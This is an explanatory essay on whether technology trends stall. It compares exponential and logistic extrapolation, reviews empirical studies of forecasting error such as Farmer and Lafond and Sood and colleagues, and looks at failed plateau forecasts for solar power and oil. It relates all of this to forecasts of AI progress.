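# Do technology trends stall? Engineering limits, failures and slow adoption, and what they mean for AI progress

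## What it means for a technology trend to stall

Technology forecasters often extrapolate, meaning they extend a past trend into the future. Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence rely on this method, and the usual objection is that technology trends stall. A stall is a lasting fall in a trend's growth rate, to zero or to a much lower level.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very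 capable AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They reached that date using a METR estimate that progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, is already about twice its historical pace.

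The other curve is the official aircraft speed record, which rose from 26 miles per hour in 1906 to 469 in 1939 and 2,193 in July 1976. A Lockheed SR-71 set the 1976 record, which still stands, as Woolen notes in *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*. Forecasts made in 1976 by extending the curve have therefore been wrong for fifty years.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage each period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then constant too. At 7% a year, the doubling time is about ten years.

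A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out the same way and then bends towards a ceiling. Its growth at any moment is proportional both to the amount already there and to the room left. The formula is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is close to a plain exponential. Growth speeds up until the midpoint, which is the inflection point, and slows after it.

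Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and compare it with a logistic curve that starts in the same way but has a ceiling of 1,024:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 964 |

The two columns differ by less than 2% for the first four years and by about 6% at year 6. By year 10, the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high as the logistic, and by year 14 it is seventeen times as high. The logistic quantity adds more units around year 10 than at any other time, so growth looks strongest then to anyone counting units. But its percentage growth has already fallen from nearly 100% a year to about 50%. The growth rate starts to slow well before the curve visibly bends.

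### Three things that can level off

People who say that a technology has levelled off may be referring to its frontier capability, product performance or diffusion. Frontier capability is the best performance any existing system achieves, however few people use it. Product performance is what an ordinary buyer can get for an ordinary price. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users, along with the changes in work and rules that its use requires. In aviation, the speed record has stood since 1976 and airlines later gave up supersonic passenger flight, but passenger numbers kept growing.

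Critics who cite the laws of physics generally mean a stall in frontier capability. Those who cite cost or lack of demand mean a stall in products. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, observes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that buyers no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. His point is about demand, and engineers may still be able to build them. Critics who cite habits, training, regulation or missing infrastructure mean a stall in the number of users.

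The difference matters for AI forecasts. A prediction that AI will automate AI research concerns a few systems in a few laboratories, so slow uptake by hospitals or law firms would be little evidence against it. But a prediction about economic growth can fail just because uptake is slow, even if the best models improve every month.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Much of the current argument goes back to an essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argued that forecasters extend the recent pace of change in a straight line, when the pace itself is rising. He attributed the rise to a feedback loop. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective it attracts more money, which speeds up the loop further. He expected this to lead to the "Singularity", change so fast and deep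 that it breaks with all earlier history.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's essay already accepts the critics' most common objection, that any particular method of improving a technology follows an S-curve and runs out. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019. But he counted it as only the fifth method to drive computing forward, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected a sixth, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over. His claim is about the long trend across successive technologies, so showing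 that one of them is near its limit does not refute it.

Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, and W grows at a rate proportional to spending times V, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

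The model's prediction depends on its constant of proportionality, which implies that a given amount of computing adds as much useful knowledge late in the process as it did early on. If new knowledge becomes harder to find as the stock of it grows, the same equations give slower than exponential growth. The twentieth-century data fit the optimistic assumption reasonably well, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will continue to hold.

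Kurzweil also addressed the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as when rabbits reached Australia and multiplied until food and space ran short. He argued that technological evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, the ever better tools it produces and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions around it. Matter and energy do ultimately limit computing, but in Kurzweil's models computing does not get near that limit this century.

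### Modis: growth under competition is logistic

Modis also uses the example of rabbits, but in a fenced field, where their numbers follow a logistic curve. According to Modis, epidemics, rumours, the sales of a successful product and the spread of a new technology follow the same kind of curve. On this view, every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, before the bend is visible.

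This alone does not contradict Kurzweil, who accepts S-curves and relies on new ones to succeed the old. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis agrees that a new S-curve may start where the last one ended, but argues that a period of slow growth separates the two. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. As a first approximation, Modis expects a lull to last about as long as the burst before it. The small curves are also part of a larger S-curve, which levels off too.

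The two accounts disagree about timing. If a successor is ready before the old method fails, the overall trend barely dips. If engineers start looking for one only after the failure, there is a lull, possibly of decades. Kurzweil's computing data support the first pattern, while the Italian railways support the second. A general law of growth seems unlikely to settle which pattern applies to a new case.

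Modis also tries to estimate how much growth is left in a trend that looks exponential. An exponential exceeds its matching logistic curve by 15% once the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, and a gap that large is hard to miss. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below 13%, with a ceiling at least seven times today's level. Modis also argues that no growth process below 10% of its ceiling can seriously affect society, so if the trend already does, its ceiling is at most about ten times today's level.

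The lower bound on remaining growth follows arithmetically if the curve is logistic. The upper bound comes from an analogy with tree seedlings, which are vulnerable to rabbits and other animals while small. Computer chips are a counterexample, because they already mattered a great deal when a thousandfold improvement was still to come. Intel's Pentium of 1993 had about three million transistors, and personal computers were already changing office work by then. The Intel chip that Modis tentatively listed for 2012 had about three billion.

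### Nordmann: the simple-minded extension of a line

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, doubts that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, mainly saw the growth of information technology. He argues that the productivity charts that rise steeply after 1750 reflect the spread of capitalism, and that an economy can grow through new markets and a finer division of labour without a matching advance in technology.

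The grandmother comparison is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it looks. It counts inventions that changed life in ordinary households, while his chart shows calculations per dollar, so both could be right.

Nordmann also argues that even if technology had accelerated, the projection to the Singularity would be only a "simple-minded" extension of an existing pattern. Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to meet it. Enthusiasts then applied the curve to fields with no such road map, such as brain–computer interfaces. A person could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through such an interface in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later, so some expected the devices to match the speed of speech by 2020. The calculation left out the intense concentration that users needed for every bit. To remove that burden, researchers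 would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and a trend in bits per minute doesn't show when they will.

This seems the most useful of the criticisms because it applies case by case. To answer it, a forecaster has to explain what has been driving the trend and whether the same cause will continue to operate. The criticism doesn't show that any given trend will stop.

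### How Modis's forecasts have fared

Unlike most critics, Modis attached dates to the alternative. He collected 302 turning points in the history of the universe from more than a dozen sources and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and he treated all milestones as equally important, so a shorter gap after a milestone means that it brought more change. Kurzweil used the same data for a central graph in a 2005 book. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, a later treatment of the dispute, describes two ways to read the data, as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

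The two fits give very different forecasts. Modis calculated that the exponential fit put new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

The exponential schedule plainly failed. Modis, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pointed out that its first three dates had passed without a milestone, and suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Then AI arrived early. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts it as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023 and expects the next around 2050. By Modis's own dating,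 then, the exponential forecast for the next milestone was fourteen years too early and the logistic one ten years too late. (The comparison is a loose one, since the newer list has only 14 milestones and starts with fire.)

The predicted peak has also moved. In the 2012 fit, change was greatest in the mid-1990s, while the newer fit puts AI at the peak and the decline after it. The dates Modis lists show no decline so far. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. The predicted slowdown is entirely in the future, so it is also an extrapolation.

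A problem with the data also affects both readings. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and Modis concedes that this alone could explain why milestones seem to become more frequent towards the present.

Some of the more ordinary forecasts are easier to check. In 2012 Modis wrote that the Internet rush was over for the time being. He expected the share of people online to level off at 72% in the United States, about 67% in the European Union, and 33% elsewhere within ten years, and to grow again only after a lull of roughly a decade. Today about nine in ten Americans and Europeans are online, and well over half of everyone else. In the same chapter, Modis forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 had 57 billion, about eighteen times as many as the Intel chip of 2012. Modis was right that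 there would be no explosion by 2022, but he set these ceilings too low.

### What can make a trend stall

Predicting what will stop a trend requires looking at causes, which a curve fitted to past data does not reveal. Five causes come up repeatedly in the history of technology.

- **Physical limits** cap what a given design can do, however much its makers spend.
- **Steps that no longer pay** are improvements that engineers know how to make but that cost more than buyers will give for them.
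- **Engineering failure** covers machines and structures that break, run far over budget or never work as planned, and the caution that follows.
- **Rising research effort** means that each further doubling takes more researchers or more money than the last, which is how Kurzweil's constant would fail.
- **Slow diffusion** can hold down the number of users for decades while the best systems go on improving.

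## How well extrapolation has forecast past technologies

Famous examples are weak evidence of how well extrapolation works, because it is easy to find both trends that stopped and trends that continued. A fairer test is to take a large set of technologies, make forecasts from many past dates using only the data available at the time, and measure the errors. The literature on this is fairly small. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation. Forecasters still don't agree on which method is best.

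### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Oxford researchers Farmer and Lafond tested a simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, television sets, beer and many chemicals. Costs fell at very different rates, by about 40% a year for transistors, about 10% for solar modules and about 2% for milk.

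The forecast treats cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The term n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Many forecasters instead fit a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which assumes that costs return to the old line after a bad year. In a random walk, progress resumes at its usual pace from wherever costs now stand. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts than the straight line on average, especially over short periods.

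To test the method, they went back to a given year, estimated μ as the average of the previous five yearly changes, and extended the trend from that year's cost. They compared the forecasts with the actual costs, then repeated this from the next year. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Five changes is very little data, but using so few let them make many forecasts.

### How the errors grow

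If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, is there because future shocks accumulate. The second is there because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift, only an average of m noisy changes, and any mistake in the yearly rate is multiplied by the number of years. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

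Farmer and Lafond estimate that K is 0.15 for solar modules. With that value and an m of 20, the bracketed term for a forecast 10 years ahead is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √15, or about 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8, so a typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. At 20 years, the bracketed term is 40 and the typical miss is a factor of about 2.6.

The real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because the shocks are autocorrelated. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one, so good and bad years cancel out less. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the next year. The variance is then K²A/(1 + θ²), where

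A = −2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m)

They chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the observed errors, and this single value fitted well across almost the whole range from 1 to 20 years. In the example, the typical misses rise from 1.8 and 2.6 to about 2.2 and 3.6. They are larger still for a forecaster with only five past changes to go on:

| Years ahead | 20 past changes, independent shocks | 20 past changes, θ = 0.63 | 5 past changes, θ = 0.63 |
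|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

Once τ is greater than m, the second term in the bracket is the larger one. So when forecasters extend a trend further ahead than it reaches back, their main problem is that they don't know its true rate. METR's time-horizon series, which starts with models from 2019, is short in this sense. (Farmer and Lafond only tested costs, so applying their formula to AI capability would be a guess.)

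These errors matter less when the trend is fast. At solar's rate, costs fall by a factor of about 7.4 in 20 years. An error of up to the typical factor of 3.6 would put the actual fall between twofold and 27-fold. That range is wide, but costs fall throughout it. Using 33 past changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Prices have since fallen faster than their central forecast.

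Faster trends were also noisier. On the line Farmer and Lafond fitted across technologies, the noise term K is about 0.06 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year. A forecaster should therefore expect much larger misses on a very fast trend. But the noise grows no faster than the rate of progress, so fast trends don't seem any more likely to reverse.

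### How often the trends broke

Some of the 53 technologies went through structural breaks, which are changes in the trend itself, such as a stall. Farmer and Lafond neither modelled nor removed these breaks, so the measured errors include their effect. They concluded that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors also kept shrinking as they used more past data, increasing m from 4 to 16. The errors shrank roughly as they would if each technology had a stable rate of progress. If rates changed often, old data would have been misleading and forecasts based on only the last few years would have done best.

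The evidence is weaker at long range. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which is what a few stalls would produce. Judging by the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for any 20-year forecasts, and almost half of those forecasts are about the price of American milk. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but the 20-year forecasts still cover only nine technologies.

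Forecasts can also underestimate progress. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower cost declines than occurred.

Extrapolating use seems riskier than extrapolating cost. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy to 20% of energy consumption by 2027, but warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. Their forecast of solar's use was therefore far too high, even though its cost fell faster than they had forecast.

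### Performance improves in steps

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied performance instead of cost. It covered 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, it recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured in lumens per watt for lamps, for example. This gave 804 technology-years of data.

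In the Step And Wait model, performance stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat again. One part of the model predicts the size of the next jump (the step), and the other predicts the time until it happens (the wait). Both quantities follow gamma distributions, a flexible family for positive numbers. The model estimates each technology's typical step and wait partly from that technology's history and partly from the other technologies, so it can forecast even a technology with a short record.

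The researchers held back the last five years of data for each technology and compared several models on them. The table gives the median error in log performance and as a factor.

| Forecast | Median error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.6 |

Over a five-year test, exponential extrapolation did worse than assuming no progress at all. This result is less damning than it looks, because five years is a short test for these technologies. For the median technology, steps came about four and a half years apart on average, so only about one would have fallen within the test. A forecast of no progress is hard to beat over so short a period, but it would be very poor over 20 years.

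The advantage of Step And Wait is also modest. When Sood and colleagues added information such as the year of a technology's introduction and the number of its competitors, Step And Wait's median error fell to 0.13, against about 0.30 for the exponential and the logistic. It was best or joint best for 10 of the 25 technologies. But when they measured error as a percentage of the performance level, all three models had the same error, 7%. Every model they tested was wrong by a factor of three or more on LED lighting.

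The estimated steps and waits differ a great deal between technologies:

| Technology | Average wait (years) | Average step (performance multiplied by) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Fibre optics | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| LED lighting | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Galvanic-cell batteries | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Optical storage | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Gas-discharge lighting | 14.0 | 1.3 |
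| Incandescent lighting | 19.7 | 1.1 |

A technology can start improving again after a very long pause. Sood and Tellis (2010) report in *Demystifying Disruption* that gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years and then regained the lead. In 2005 they had reported that 14 technologies from four markets improved in steps, with little progress in between, rather than along a single S-curve.

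Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improve in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. This is some evidence against Nordmann's doubt that progress has accelerated. However, many of the newer technologies in the sample store or transmit data, while the oldest are batteries and lamps, so the pattern may partly reflect a difference between digital and other technologies.

### Are the steps real?

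A chart of the best product sold to date can never fall, so it has to consist of flat stretches and jumps. This makes it hard to know how much of the pattern comes from the engineering and how much from how researchers measure it.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components and looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a substantial advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79% of the total on average. But M'Hamdi and Jeong warn that their cumulative measure itself creates steps, and that gaps in the data can make several years of progress look like one jump.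 They have not yet compared their results with what smooth progress would look like under the same measure. Flat stretches are clearly common in such records, but the evidence that engineering itself advances in jumps is weaker.

They also tried to predict when each of 204 capabilities would next advance. Advances occurred in about 11% of the cases they tested. A model based on each capability's own history had no lower average squared error than giving every case an 11% chance. Adding twenty measures of the surrounding market, including competition and the number of products, made the forecasts worse.

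Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found a similar pattern in 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including 385 AI tasks, in fields from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. New records came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next one tended to take. A task's recent history therefore helps predict its near future. Over the long run, though, the total number of records varied far more between tasks than it would if records arrived independently.

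Yin and Wang measure waiting time in attempts, not years. In a field like AI, a wait of many attempts may take little time if the number of attempts is growing quickly. Yin and Wang also count records without measuring how large each one is, so their results are of little use for predicting how fast performance will grow.

### Why costs look smoother

The studies by Farmer and Lafond and by Sood and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to, because the first concerns cost and the second concerns the best performance on sale. A manufacturer can make the same lamp a little more cheaply every year while the best lamp on the market does not improve. Many of the cost figures are also yearly averages, which smooths them further.

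The time scale matters too. LED lighting improved in steps, by a factor of about 1.4 every 3.6 years on average, or roughly 10% a year. A two-year forecast based on that average will often be wrong, because many two-year periods contain no step. Over 20 years there would be five or six steps, and the total should be fairly close to the forecast unless the steps shrink or the waits lengthen. In the random-walk model, a pause is a run of bad shocks. Solar module costs, for instance, strayed far from their trend line in the early 2000s. The trend continued, but the deviation is one reason the error range for solar is so wide.

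This gives a rough way to judge a trend that has gone flat. Three years without improvement would have been quite ordinary for car batteries but alarming for magnetic storage, where improvements came little more than a year apart on average.

### The technologies that are missing

Both datasets probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond collected whatever cost records they could find, covering 66 technologies, then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. The 13 include commodities such as crude oil and corn, but also gas-fired power plants and nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. The results therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that went on to improve, which is an easier test than forecasting every technology that once looked promising.

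Technologies that companies abandon also leave short records. With m = 5, a technology needs seven years of data to yield one forecast, so one abandoned after six years yields none. After that, the number of forecasts grows roughly with the square of the record's length. Transistors, with 38 years of data, yield 528 possible forecasts, while the sweetener sorbitol, with eight, yields three. Sood and colleagues studied only technologies that had reached the market, and they had to drop one type of lamp from the test because it had only one observation.

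The test may also have missed a large structural break. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of the chemical series end together because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A year later, the oil shock drove up the price of the raw material for plastics and many other chemicals.

Farmer and Lafond checked that their results hold up when they randomly remove half of the technologies. That is reassuring about the technologies in their data, but it can't correct for those that were never included. The bias is probably worst for young technologies, because companies will abandon many of them before anyone compiles a long record. The measured errors seem a much better guide for a technology that has already improved steadily for 20 years.

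## Why early data cannot show where a trend will level off

No quantity can grow exponentially for ever, so people who say that every exponential becomes an S-curve are right. But this is equally true of a trend that will bend next year and one that will bend in fifty years. To be useful in a forecast the claim needs a date, and the obvious place to look for one is the curve so far. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. ("Sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve.)

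### Growth and damping

Sandberg and colleagues write the logistic curve as a growth term multiplied by a damping term:

y′ = k · y · H(y), where H(y) = 1 − y/L

Here y is the current level, y′ is how fast it is rising, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The damping term H starts close to 1 and falls to zero as y approaches L.

The ceiling appears only in the damping term, which barely slows growth early on. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of k. At 0.1%, it is 99.9% of k. So to tell a ceiling 100 times today's level from one 1,000 times today's level, a forecaster has to detect a difference of less than 1% in the growth rate. If k is 40% a year, that means telling 39.6% from 39.96%. Real data are far too noisy for this. Yearly shocks to solar module costs, for example, are typically around 15%.

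After the inflection point, the reverse is true, and new data pin down the ceiling but add little about k. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) describes a similar problem with early data in simulated experiments on logistic growth. Even deliberately changing the ceiling for a while did little to help estimate the curve's parameters if the change came early.

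More precise measurement would solve the problem only if the trend were known to be logistic. In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, H(y) is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. There is no damping until y reaches half the ceiling, L, so the curve is purely exponential up to that point. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, half the lowest ceiling, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before then could not distinguish them.

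An attentive forecaster gets some warning before a logistic curve reaches its inflection point, but gets none from this other curve, which still looks exponential at 49% of its ceiling. Modis expected the difference from an exponential to show at 13%.

The example is artificial, but something similar can happen when a technology spreads through groups that behave differently. Early sales figures come entirely from enthusiasts, so if everyone else decides differently, those figures contain no information about how many people will eventually buy. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different immunity and incubation periods in each. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely.

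### Forecasts that put the turning point at today

In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues let a contagion spread through a model population and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as data came in. Until the true inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Estimated ceilings therefore also tend towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. A forecaster using this method would have predicted at almost every stage that growth was about to slow.

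A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports logistic fits to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, meaning the curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data, yet the forecasts were highly sensitive to the last data point. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14 million infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

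They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, but even this requires some knowledge of the process. If damping is strong at low levels and then eases, the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound.

### When a fitted ceiling can be trusted

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, is more hopeful. Alain Debecker and Modis generated artificial data from logistic curves, added random noise and made some 35,000 fits. They varied how much of the curve the data covered and how noisy each point was, then tabulated the errors. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (In a later article Modis puts the confidence at 95%.)

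This agrees with Sandberg and colleagues more than it seems to. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half of its range, which is where Sandberg and colleagues also expect the ceiling to become visible. Forecasters also can't tell whether their data cover half of the range unless they already know the ceiling. And because Debecker and Modis drew all their data from logistic curves, their error estimates leave out the risk that the real curve has some other shape.

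In a contribution to Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues' *Forecasting* (2020), Modis warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports that his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he notes was within the expected margin of error.

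In the same article, Modis thought that Microsoft's market niche might be about half full in 2007, and he favoured a curve on which its yearly revenue would peak and then decline. Revenue instead rose from $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to $282 billion in 2025. Modis had made an exception for a change big enough to turn Microsoft into a different "species", and its move into cloud computing may qualify. But such changes often keep a trend going, so a forecast that excludes them is of limited use.

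### Solar power and peak oil

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections of solar power every year. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, for a long time each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data and then kept yearly installations roughly flat. Yearly installations stop rising at the inflection point of an S-curve, so each edition in effect put that point at its own publication date.

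The table compares four official projections with what happened, all in gigawatts (GW) of capacity. The first projection comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010), and the third from *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The other two are IEA figures from pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The 2025 outcomes come from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) for China and IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) for the world.

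| Projection | Projected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010: China's total | 30 in 2025, 80 in 2035 | 383 added in 2025 alone |
| IEA, 2012: world total | Just over 600 in 2035 | 2,960 by the end of 2025 |
| EIA, 2016: total in OECD Europe | 93 in 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Over 300 in the European Union by the end of 2024 |
| IEA, 2018: yearly world additions | Falling to 90 by 2035 | About 690 in 2025 |

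According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), the IEA says these scenarios are not forecasts and only show where existing and announced policies would lead. That is a fair defence of any one edition, since governments did later adopt stronger policies, but it is less convincing as an explanation for missing in the same direction year after year. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who favour an all-renewable energy system, reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that they were largely accurate on total energy demand but far too low on solar. Even the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The world passed that level in 2025, even on the lower count of 664 GW in Casey's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* (2026).

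In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that cumulative oil extraction follows an S-curve, so that yearly production follows a bell-shaped one. As Sandberg and colleagues recount, he predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. US production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to about 5 million by 2008. Then hydraulic fracturing opened up shale deposits, and by 2024 production was above 13 million. World production did not peak on Hubbert's schedule, or on those of the many later forecasters who said the peak was close.

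Famous failures like these don't show how often forecasters predict a plateau too early, and forecasters also miss stalls, as they did with aircraft speed. But the curve was unreliable even though oil is finite and there were decades of good production data. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives other cases, including United Nations projections of birth rates and an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026.

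### Lindy's law

Someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend can still use its age to guess roughly how long it will last. Under Lindy's law, a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Alexander recommends this as the default for people who treat AI progress as a black box.

The rule follows from assuming that the observer meets the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend will last T years in total and is now t years old. The fraction of its life already past, f = t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that f is at most t/(t + s). Since f is uniform, the probability of this is

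P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

Setting s equal to t gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. (The average remaining life is infinite, because the formula allows for some extremely long-lived trends.)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. But other start dates are just as easy to defend:

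| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Lasts at least 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, first AI research workshop at Dartmouth | 70 | 3% | 88% |
| 2012, neural networks win a major image-recognition contest | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 8 | 20% | 44% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, first "reasoning" models | 2 | 50% | 17% |

The rule gives no way to choose between these rows, and the answers range from 3% to 50%. It is also unclear what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, which includes speeding up, so the 22% is not the chance of a stall. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical pace, the trend may already have changed shape, and its age would have to be counted from that change.

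The assumption that people ask at a random moment is doubtful too. They tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become conspicuous, which could be early or late in its life. The rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. The risk of ending is about 14% a year for a trend that is seven years old, and half that at 14 years. This may be right for a trend with a durable cause, but a trend that is using up a fixed resource becomes more likely to end as it ages.

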